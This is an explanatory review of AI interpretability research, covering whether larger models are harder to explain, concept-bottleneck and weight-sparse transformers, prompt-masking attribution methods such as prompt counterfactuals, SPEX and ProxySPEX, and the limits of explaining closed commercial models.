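Larger models can take more computation to explain. Searching for a circuit, for example, takes far more computation in Chinchilla than in GPT-2 small. But a single neuron or concept isn't necessarily harder to understand in a larger model. Two teams have measured this in models of different sizes, and neither found a clear trend towards harder explanations.

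### 130,000 judgements of vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger image classifiers are easier to understand. They had two reasons to think so. Earlier work had found that models trained on more images make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognise. Larger models also have more units (neurons, or filters that a network applies across the whole image), so they may need less superposition.

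The team compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two designs came in two versions, one trained on 1 million images and the other on 400 million. They picked 84 units at random from each model and tested how well people could predict what activates them.

Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then had to choose which of two new images activates the unit more. In some trials the examples were real photographs, and in others they were synthetic pictures that a program had generated to activate the unit strongly. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the team's quality checks.

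With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who recognised the pattern in 60% of trials and guessed in the rest would get the same score. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and neither model size nor the amount of training data had a noticeable effect. People scored slightly lower with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic pictures helped people less than photographs did for every model, and scores with synthetic pictures tended to be lower for more accurate models.

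The 80% figure applies only to the most extreme images. The team repeated the test on two of the models with new, slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply with photographs and were close to chance with synthetic images. Similarly, the label for Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate feature was a poor fit for weak activations. People therefore understood only part of what the units do, in both small and large models.

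The models in the study span a 13-fold range of sizes and also differ in design. Zimmermann and colleagues thought that adding larger models was unlikely to change the results much, but the largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest one they tested. The study also examined only single units, so it would miss any cleaner concepts that larger models may store along directions that don't line up with units.

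Even if each unit is equally easy to understand, a model with more units takes longer to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary would cost about $43 million.

### A model trained to use labelled concepts

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) claims that the kind of model the company builds becomes easier to understand as it gets larger. The article summarises research by Madsen and colleagues on Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

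Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a model that has already been trained. Guide Labs instead chose the concepts before training and trained the model to use them. A language model assigned about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages of text. The team grouped similar tags and had a language model name each group, producing about 33,700 labels that ranged from broad subjects to tones of voice. Another model then used these labels to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

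The team also checked whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators tried to name concepts from only their most typical words. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and incoherent words in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, people who didn't know where the names came from rated the automatic names 3.98 on a five-point scale and names written by other people 3.50. The automatic names are therefore reasonable when a concept's words have something in common, but for a noticeable minority of concepts the words may not.

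In Steerling-8B, a concept layer sits between the transformer and the last step, which turns activations into scores for the possible next tokens. The layer splits the transformer's final activation h into three lists of numbers:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the directions of the known concepts, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The list u is a similar sum over about 101,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder, ε, is everything else. Each token y has its own list of weights W, and its score is the activation multiplied by those weights, so the score splits in the same way:

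score(y) = k · W + u · W + ε · W

Suppose the known concepts contribute 3 points to a token's score, the discovered concepts 5 and the remainder −1. The score is then exactly 7. We can also divide the 3 points among the individual known concepts.

This split would be exact for any list of concepts, even 33,000 random directions, because the remainder is whatever is left over. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the split would be uninformative in practice if the remainder accounted for most of the total, so they use training to prevent this. The model has to predict which labels apply to each passage, and the discovered concepts have to reconstruct what the known ones miss without repeating them. Training also randomly switches off part of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

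### Effects of model size and training data

The team measured four properties of the concept layer.

| Measure | What it tests | Better | Improves mainly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Does the layer detect the labelled concepts in new text? | Lower | Model size |
| Independence loss | Do the known and discovered parts overlap? | Lower | Model size |
| Concept contribution | How much of a score comes from concepts, known or discovered, and not from the remainder? | Higher | Both |
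| Concept alignment | Do the words that a concept makes more likely fit its label? | Higher | Training data |

A language model rated each concept's alignment from 1 to 5. The other three measures were calculated on text the models had not seen in training.

To separate the effects of size and data, the team trained models at four levels of computation for each of two designs, one that writes token by token and one that fills in blanks. At each level, it trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total computation stayed about the same. It then fitted this formula to each measure m:

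m(P, D) = e ± (A / Pᵅ + B / Dᵝ)

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α, β and e are constants fitted to the data. As P and D grow, the two fractions shrink and the measure approaches e. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise. For the independence loss in the design that fills in blanks, α is 0.904 and β is 0.659, so doubling the parameters cuts the first fraction by 47% and doubling the training tokens cuts the second by 37%. The effect on the measure also depends on the initial size of each fraction.

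All four measures improved with total computation in both designs. A formula based only on computation explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models, depending on the measure and design. A formula with separate terms for size and data explained 62% to 94%, though we would expect some of that better fit anyway because it has five adjustable constants instead of three. Still, among models trained with equal computation, the larger ones consistently detected concepts better and kept the known and discovered parts more separate, while those trained on more text had concepts that matched their labels better. No single division of computation between model size and training text is therefore best for all four measures.

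### Forecasts for Steerling-8B

Before comparing Steerling-8B with the forecasts, the team fitted both formulas to the small models alone. Steerling-8B had trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Forecast from computation | Forecast from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
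| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs reports that three measures came close to their forecasts and that the independence loss was better than predicted, which is true for the simpler formula. The formula that fitted the small models better gave a forecast of 0.62 for the independence loss, and the actual value was two and a half times as high. Alignment was slightly worse than both forecasts.

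The team also changed the training method for the last 150 billion tokens, so the actual values don't reflect scaling alone. It extended the penalty on overlap and switched off more of the remainder. During this stage, the independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55 and the contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876.

Two of the measures got worse during training. The independence loss stayed low for most of the first 1.2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply to about 2.7 in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to a schedule that hid more and more of the text as training went on, combined with less use of the correct labels. They had not seen the effect in their small trial runs. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of training and fell to 3.73 by the end, although the model kept training on more text. A smooth curve through small models can therefore miss problems that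 appear only in a long training run.

The concept layer does not seem to have made Steerling-8B much less capable. On average, its benchmark results were within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ from it in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the layer's effect. The small models provide better evidence because the team trained each design with and without the layer. It found that the layer had only a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with computation. The layer's share of the parameters also shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B.

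### Limits of the four measures

The concept loss is only 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve because nearly all of the 33,700 labels are absent from any given passage. In the team's test, the automatic annotator predicted about eight concepts per passage. If eight is typical, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, whatever the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023. The share of concepts that the layer finds and the share of its detections that are correct would be more useful measures.

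The independence loss has a different weakness. It depends on the size of the numbers in k and u as well as on how much the two lists overlap. Halving every number in both would reduce the loss by a factor of 16 without separating the concepts any better. Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from smaller numbers in k and u.

The contribution measure includes discovered concepts, which have no labels from the concept library. In the invented example above, the measure would be (3 + 5) / (3 + 5 + 1), or 89%, although the known concepts account for only a third of the total. For the same reason, Steerling-8B's 87.6% is not the share of its predictions that we can explain in words.

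A more basic limit is that the list of known concepts stayed the same while the models grew. For illustration, a small model with activations 512 numbers long would have about 66 known concepts per dimension, while a model with 4,096 numbers would have about 8. Guide Labs itself suggests that larger models may do better because they have more room. But an ordinary model can use extra room to learn more concepts. The study is therefore good evidence that a fixed list of concepts fits more easily into a larger model, but much weaker evidence that everything a larger model learns is easier to understand.

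The concept layer also can't explain how the transformer below it works. For "36+59=", it might attribute the answer to a concept such as "arithmetic", but it would not show the parallel routes that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Madsen and colleagues claim only that a user can trace an output to inputs, concepts and similar training texts, and say they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

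Steering is a stricter test of the concepts than the four measures, because it checks whether they affect what the model writes. After the first stage of training, the team added the directions of 72 random concepts to the model's activations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the resulting texts scored 1.07 for the presence of the concept, against 0.91 when the team described the concept in the prompt instead. But their quality was much lower, at 0.97 against 1.59. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the team steered. Further training that included practice at steering raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. The concepts therefore influence the output, but less reliably than the exact arithmetic might suggest.

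The company that built the model made these measurements, and it has a commercial interest in the result. An outside team could test the claim by lengthening the list of concepts as the model gets larger, and by having people instead of a language model judge whether each concept fits its label.

### Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

OpenAI researchers tried another way of training a model to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

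The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with the same overall performance on code. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on it.

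One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has just nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the signal from the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. A higher average indicates a list nested inside another. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The team therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This confirmed prediction is stronger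 evidence for the explanation than a plausible description of the circuit would be.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The tests included OpenAI's coding model and Pythia-70M, a small ordinary language model.

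The effect of size depends on which parameters we count. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to explain. When they kept the total number of weights the same and set more of them to zero, the model's circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. A larger model can therefore be easier to explain than a smaller one of equal ability, if the extra size keeps its parts separate.

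Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 117 million parameters of GPT-2 small. The three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of work each, even though they chose circuits that looked simple. They conclude that their method can't fully explain the most capable models, and that training such models to be sparse from the start isn't feasible.

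Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one by training the two together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for whether a quotation mark is single or double and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The results are preliminary and cover only two simple tasks.

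### How far an explanation can be compressed

Some researchers doubt that any method could make a very large model understandable. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025) that such a model cannot be compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind.

A counting argument supports the view that larger models are harder to explain. An n-bit description can distinguish at most 2ⁿ models, so if training has put a billion independent bits of information into a model, an exact description needs at least a billion bits. If a model stores one such bit per parameter, an exact description of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill a gigabyte, or about a thousand books of a million characters each. At a book a week, it would take 19 years to read, and the description of a trillion-parameter model would take about 2,400 years.

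One reply is that much of this length may come from the facts a model stores rather than how it uses them. A phone book with a million entries is long, but one sentence can explain how to use it. If a large model stores more facts than a small one but looks them up the same way, a short explanation of the lookup method could cover both.

But nobody knows whether the methods inside large models are that simple. The behaviour of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads turned out to be less tidy than the rule researchers guessed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect their method to produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour, and people might need other AI systems to interpret them.

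Others expect larger models to form cleaner concepts, because they have more room to store each concept separately. The results from wider sparse models support this, and so do Guide Labs' results for a fixed list of concepts. But companies usually build larger models to make them more capable, and more capable models may have more concepts to store. If the number of concepts grows as fast as the room for them, they stay just as crowded, which might be why Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from size in vision models.

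The best argument for continuing to study large models is that a useful explanation can leave out most of the model. Meta's engineers repaired a corrupted input without knowing how the rest of their advertising model worked, and an explanation of one search result can ignore nearly all of MEB's 9 billion features. Gao and colleagues suggest doing the same for language models by training a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow subject, such as deception.

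How much an explanation can leave out depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs to understand only the parts that affected that answer. Showing that the model will never deceive its users would also require her to rule out every mechanism that might cause deception on some future input. A sparse model trained on known examples of deception could miss a mechanism that none of them activates. Incomplete explanations are therefore much better suited to diagnosing a fault than to proving that a model has none, and a larger model has more unexamined parts where a fault could be.

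## Explaining a generated answer by its prompt

Masking a word in a prompt to see how the answer changes takes one more run of the model and no access to its internals, so it works on models of any size. But researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers, whose output is a label or a single number, and two generated answers are much harder to compare.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model can write 50,000²⁰ different answers of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Almost any edit to the prompt will change such an answer somewhere, so checking only whether the output changed is not much use. The answer also varies when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model praises a film in 70% of its answers to a prompt and criticises it in the rest. Two runs with that prompt will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who masks a word, runs the model once and sees praise turn into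 criticism has therefore learned very little about that word.

### How the target changes the explanation

Suppose the prompt is "Politely tell Sam the shop is closed" and the model answers "Sorry Sam, we're closed." If we ignore punctuation and treat each word of the answer as one token, the model might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.18. The table shows what could happen in this invented example when we mask one word of the prompt.

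| Masked word | Probability that the answer starts with "Sorry" | Probability of the whole answer | Share of answers saying the shop is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.18 | 98% |
| Politely | 0.05 | 0.018 | 98% |
| Sam | 0.40 | 0.00018 | 97% |
| closed | 0.40 | 0.016 | 15% |

The most important word in the prompt is "Politely" if we are explaining the first token, "Sam" if we are explaining the whole answer, and "closed" if we are explaining its meaning. Removing "Sam" makes the whole answer a thousand times less probable because the model can't predict the name, although "Sorry, we're closed" would tell the customer the same thing without it.

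Long answers have extremely small probabilities, so researchers often use perplexity instead. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. The answer to Sam has a perplexity of 1.5 with the full prompt and 8.6 with "Sam" masked. Perplexity corrects for length, but it is as sensitive to wording as probability is.

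Each token also depends on the answer's earlier tokens. With "closed" masked in the prompt, the last token of the answer still has a probability of 0.1 in the example, partly because "Sorry Sam, we're" suggests bad news. When a program scores a fixed answer, "Politely" gets credit for making "Sorry" likely, but not for any effect "Sorry" then has on the probability of "closed". If the model instead writes a new answer from the masked prompt, the result includes such indirect effects, but someone has to decide how to compare two different texts.

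### Prompt counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the credit applicant would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) identifies four difficulties in applying this idea to generated text.

| Difficulty | Their solution |
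|---|---|
| An answer is neither one number nor a label from a fixed list | A second program, the downstream classifier, gives each answer a score |
| Older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features | The user chooses which pieces to mask, such as words, sentences or whole documents |
| The explanation depends on the search and on what replaces a masked piece | The search is adjustable, and in the experiments underscores replace each masked piece |
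| The same prompt can produce different answers | The program runs each prompt several times and combines the scores |

They illustrate the last difficulty by running GPT-2 100 times on the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories had a negative tone, but some were positive. Without "horrible", the average tone became positive, though many stories were still negative. The word therefore explains why the average was negative. But removing it might not be enough to make very negative stories extremely rare, and there might be no explanation at all of what would.

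The search begins with the full prompt. If its score is above a chosen threshold, the program masks each piece in turn and runs the model again. Any piece whose removal brings the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself. The program then tries sets of two or more of the remaining pieces, smallest first, and skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. In the experiments it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

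Each explanation is minimal, meaning that no part of it would be enough on its own, but a prompt can have several explanations of different lengths. With 10 runs per prompt, testing a 12-word headline takes 130 runs for the full prompt and each single word, and another 660 for every pair of words.

### Headlines, toxic text and stories

Goethals and colleagues tested the method on two fairly small models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. In the first experiment, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. The team chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning articles, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They then looked for words whose removal brought the share of right-leaning articles below half.

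For one headline, "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", LLaMA and OLMo each wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" lowered LLaMA's count to 3, as did masking "accusation" and "after" together. OLMo's count fell to 0 when "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" was masked, and to 1 when "challenges" or even "to" was masked.

The word "to" seems unlikely to give an article a political slant. The blank itself may have changed what OLMo wrote, regardless of which word it replaced in the headline. One could test this by inserting a blank without removing a word.

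Ten runs are also too few for borderline cases. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and no single word makes any difference. Each masked version has a 17% chance of producing 4 or fewer right-leaning articles in 10 runs, in which case the masked word counts as an explanation. With 12 words, the chance of at least one false explanation is about 89%. If the true share of right-leaning articles is 80% instead, that chance falls to about 7%, so explanations of strong tendencies are much more trustworthy.

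The second experiment examined toxic text, which the models seldom produced. The team ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each, selected those that most often led to toxic output, and looked for words whose removal brought the rate below 5%. One prompt led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with LLaMA but 3 with OLMo, so an explanation for one model may not apply to another.

In the third experiment, the models continued long story prompts, and the program masked whole sentences to find out what made the continuations negative. Explanations averaged just over two sentences, compared with just over one word in the other two experiments. For a few prompts, the search ran out of time without finding an explanation.

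The team also checked, using OLMo, whether the explanations were useful for predicting or changing what the model wrote.

| Test | Result using the explanations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning articles from new headlines | 49.8% for headlines containing the words that stood out in explanations | 38.3% for random headlines |
| Right-leaning articles after rewording | 31.4% with those words replaced by synonyms | 49.8% for the original headlines |
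| Toxic output from new prompts built around five words | 3.0% with words from explanations | 2.3% with words from the prompts that were most often toxic |
| Negative tone after paraphrasing sentences | 0.28 with the sentences in the explanations paraphrased | 0.31 with random sentences paraphrased |

The differences in the first two tests are large and statistically significant, but the comparisons are weak. Headlines containing words such as "Netanyahu" and "lawsuit" cover different subjects from random headlines, and the team did not check whether replacing other words with synonyms would have helped as much.

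The last two tests have better comparisons and show much smaller benefits. If the 100 samples per method in the toxicity test are independent, the difference of 0.7 percentage points has a standard error of about 2 points, so it could easily be chance. In the paraphrasing test, the difference of 0.03 is small next to standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.37, although the random sentences were part of an explanation in 31.6% of cases, which would have narrowed the gap. The method can find words that matter in a particular prompt, but there is only modest evidence so far that these words help improve other prompts.

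### What a single score leaves out

Explaining why an answer was labeled "toxic", for example, doesn't explain why the model chose its examples, made a factual mistake or wrote three paragraphs instead of one. If masking a word in the prompt makes the answer score as less right-leaning, the score doesn't show whether the answer became more balanced, changed the subject or stopped making sense.

The explanation also applies to the language model and the classifier together. Suppose the classifier tends to label any article that mentions Netanyahu as right-leaning. His name in a headline would then be an explanation simply because the model repeats it, even if the rest of the article had no slant. Replacing the name with "Israeli prime minister" would lower the score for the same reason. One can check this by making the same replacement in the finished articles and rerunning only the classifier.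 If the score falls as much as it did when the headline was changed, the explanation is mostly about the classifier.

Goethals and colleagues also note that the search will find no explanation if a model leans right whatever the prompt contains. This result suggests that the cause lies in the model or the software around it, but experiments with the prompt can't identify that cause.

### Words that matter together

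A 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. At 10 runs each, testing every pair would take 5 million runs. Yet pairs can matter a great deal, as in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*. Suppose a model that rates the sentiment of reviews gives these scores, which are invented:

| Words kept | Score |
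|---|---|
| Both "never" and "fails" | +3 |
| Only "never" | −2 |
| Only "fails" | −2 |
| Neither | +1 |

Masking either word lowers the score by 5, but masking both lowers it by only 2. Each word has a Shapley value of 1, which makes both look mildly positive and hides that either one alone would turn the review negative.

SPEX describes the scores in a way that shows the combination. It gives every set of words T a coefficient F(T), and writes the model's output when only the words in S are kept as

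f(S) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

A set's coefficient is added if an even number of its words are kept and subtracted if the number is odd. In the example, "never" and "fails" each have a coefficient of −0.5, the empty set has 0, and the pair has by far the largest coefficient, 2. With both words kept, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3, as in the table.

With 1,000 words there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX assumes that few of them are large (sparsity) and that each large one involves just a few words. Kang and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that this is common in neural networks.

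### How SPEX finds the important sets

SPEX tests many sets of words at once by running the model on 256 carefully chosen masked prompts. Simple arithmetic on the outputs then sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups and gives the total for each. If only a few dozen coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them, so a large total usually comes from a single set of words.

To identify the set, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with certain words switched from kept to masked or from masked to kept. The total changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the switched words. Suppose the set is a single word, and we number the 1,000 words in binary, which takes ten digits. In the first repetition we switch every word whose number has a 1 as its first digit, in the second every word with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. Each sign change means the corresponding digit of the word's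 number is 1, and each unchanged sign means it is 0, so the ten repetitions identify the word.

Sets of up to five words require about 50 repetitions. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique developed for sending messages over noisy channels, to choose which words to switch, so it can tolerate some wrong signs. It also runs the whole procedure with three different groupings, because two large coefficients that share a group in one may be separate in another. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from every group that contains it, which can reveal other coefficients.

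The number of runs for n inputs is approximately

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n

or about 38,000 for a 1,000-word prompt. That is far fewer than the number of triples, and many machines can share the runs, but it is still a lot of computation for explaining one answer.

### How accurate the explanations are

Earlier methods for finding interactions calculated a score for every combination up to a chosen size, and standard benchmarks for them stop at about 20 inputs. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with these methods on short inputs and with methods that score single words on long inputs. They used film reviews of up to about 2,000 words and two sets of questions about longer passages. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions, and the quantity to be explained was the perplexity of its original answer.

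The test measured how well an explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 new, randomly masked versions of the same input. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. SPEX did about as well as the earlier interaction methods on short inputs. On long inputs, where those methods were too slow to run, it was up to about 20% more accurate than the single-word methods.

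SHAP did worse than always guessing the average, partly because it divides up the difference between the full input and a baseline and is not designed to predict what happens when half the words are missing. Still, adding up SHAP scores is a poor way to predict the effect of removing many words at once.

High accuracy on this test doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the original prompt. Each random mask hides about half the words, so nearly all masked versions of a 1,000-word prompt keep between 450 and 550 words. People don't write prompts with half the words missing, and a model may process them differently from ordinary text. Madsen and colleagues raised the same objection about unfamiliar baselines.

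For one set of questions, people had marked the sentences that contain the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other interaction methods did, and in one case with 128 sentences, it ranked the three correct ones as the most important group of three. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human labels show which parts of the text people considered relevant, but not whether those parts should matter separately or only together, which is what SPEX is meant to find. It also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of data sets.

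### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

According to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many because it also assumes that if a set of words is important, the smaller sets inside it usually are too. For example, if three sentences matter together, some pairs of them probably matter as well.

They checked this on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, running SPEX until its predictions reached an R² above 0.9. When they dropped one member from an important set, the smaller set was also important more than 80% of the time. That figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because an important single word counts as a success if the empty set is also on the list, and the empty set's coefficient is just the model's average output.

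ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the language model, and trains many small decision trees to predict the model's outputs. It can then calculate the trees' coefficients exactly without running the language model again. It keeps the largest coefficients, and about 200 are usually enough. Decision trees suit this assumption because they add one word at a time, so they can easily pair a new word with one that already matters.

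On four data sets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate on average than a linear model that scores single inputs. It was about three times as fast as SPEX with a small language model and five times as fast with a larger model that matches images to captions. The overall speedup was less than tenfold because training the trees also takes time. The inputs in these tests had at most 512 parts, so the saving for longer prompts is less certain.

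### When the assumptions fail

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the important sets are not sparse. Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 votes and asks whether "yes" or "no" won. Every vote matters about equally, so at least 1,000 coefficients of similar size fall into 256 groups, about four in each, and SPEX could rarely isolate one. A simple linear model would do better because the votes mostly add up.

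If the prompt asks whether the number of "yes" votes is odd or even, the output depends on all the votes together. A single coefficient captures this dependence, which makes it as sparse as possible, but the coefficient belongs to a set of 1,000 words, and SPEX searches for sets of about five.

Random masking can also make important facts look unimportant. If an answer requires ten separate facts from the prompt, a random mask keeps all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so the model will almost always fail and none of the facts will seem to matter much. If the prompt instead repeats one fact ten times, at least one copy nearly always survives, so no single copy will seem to matter much. Both cases are plausible, because difficult questions often require several facts and long documents often repeat important ones.

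ProxySPEX is also weaker when a large set of inputs affects the output but the smaller sets inside it don't. Butler and colleagues simulated this with ten random sets of five inputs and found that the trees did poorly. If no single input has any effect by itself, there is no basis for choosing the right one for a tree's first split.

Even correct interactions can be hard to interpret. On a model that answers questions about pictures, SPEX found a positive interaction between the parts of a photograph showing a dog and those showing a basketball, which fits the model's answer, "A dog playing with a basketball". It also found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which means they carry overlapping information. Two hundred coefficients like these would be slow to read, and both teams say better visualisation is needed.

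### Generated and edited images

As Schneider describes, a diffusion model trains on examples of pictures gradually turning into noise and learns to reverse the process, turning random noise into a picture step by step. When it generates an image, the prompt guides the steps, and each step starts from the picture the previous step produced.

The random starting noise makes it harder to explain a picture by its prompt, because it is effectively a second, large input. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colours each, it can contain 786,432 numbers. A small early difference can also grow. If each step enlarged it by 5%, it would be more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. Masking "red" in "a red car by a lake" might therefore move the car or change the shoreline as well as the colour. To measure a word's effect fairly, one should compare pictures made with and without the word from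 the same starting noise, then repeat the comparison with several other starting noises. Testing 30 versions of a prompt with 10 noises and 50 steps each would take 15,000 steps.

Image editing is a little easier because the original picture limits how much can change. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis at the University of Hull, explains edits made with instructions such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The method, gSMILE, has four steps:

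1. Create variations of the instruction and generate an edited image from each.
2. Measure how far each image is from the one produced by the full instruction, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it would take to turn one distribution into another.
3. Give more weight to variations that are close to the original instruction.
4. Use linear regression to predict the distances from the words that are present. The size of each word's coefficient shows its influence.

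The third step keeps the explanation closer to the real instruction than SPEX's random masks do. But the regression scores each word separately, so it can't show that two words matter only together. The snow instruction has seven words and 21 pairs of words, so a regression that also scored pairs would have 29 coefficients, including the constant. Many of the tests used 30 variations, which would be far too few to estimate those coefficients reliably.

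In a thesis, Dehghani found that the image-editing model Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snowy scenes only when the instruction included "snowing". Noun, adjective and verb forms of the word also led to different sets of images. Dehghani concludes that the word scores are robust and match what people expect.

One test in the thesis compares the scores with a list of words that ought to matter. If the model really relied on "weather", a faithful explanation would do badly on that test. The thesis also tests how well the regression predicts the changes in the images, which is better evidence of faithfulness. But even an accurate prediction shows only how much an image changed. A high score for "snowing" doesn't show whether removing the word took away the snow, darkened the sky or moved a tree.

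### Closed commercial models

Methods that vary only the prompt are often the only ones available for commercial models. Customers can send text to such a model and read its answers, but usually can't inspect its parameters, activations or training data. Without that access, they can't train a sparse autoencoder on the model or trace its circuits. Only the developer can do that, as Anthropic did with Claude.

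Prompt counterfactuals need only the answers and a classifier. SPEX also needs a number for each run. In the trolley experiment with GPT-4o mini, that number was the model's score for the answer "true". For a longer answer, the customer would need the probability of the original text under each masked prompt, which a commercial service may not provide. The customer could estimate a probability by counting answers over repeated runs, but with 10 runs the standard error can be as high as 16 percentage points.

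Running 38,000 masked versions of a 1,000-word prompt means sending the model about 50 million tokens. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, one explanation would cost $50, plus the cost of generating the answers. An engineer investigating a serious failure might well pay this, but a company could not pay it for every answer.

A customer may also not know everything the model receives. Schneider describes systems in which software searches the web and adds the results to the prompt, along with instructions for using them. If the customer masks a word in her question, the search may return different pages. She would then measure the word's effect on the whole system, including the search engine, and could not tell how much of that effect was due to the model. The provider may also add instructions that she can't see or mask, or replace the model with a new version between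 two runs.

These limits could matter legally. As Goethals and colleagues point out, Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that significantly harm them. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system. A bank that uses a closed model might have to base its explanation almost entirely on experiments with prompts and whatever reasons the model generates when asked.

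## The reasons a model writes for its own answer

The easiest way to explain a generated answer is to ask the model for its reasons. A bank whose model turns down a loan applicant can get a convincing explanation within seconds. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and companies now train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, it was 16 of 42. But language models learn to write plausible text, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way.

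### Three claims about written reasoning

People who trust written reasoning may be relying on any of three claims, and each can be true when the others are false.

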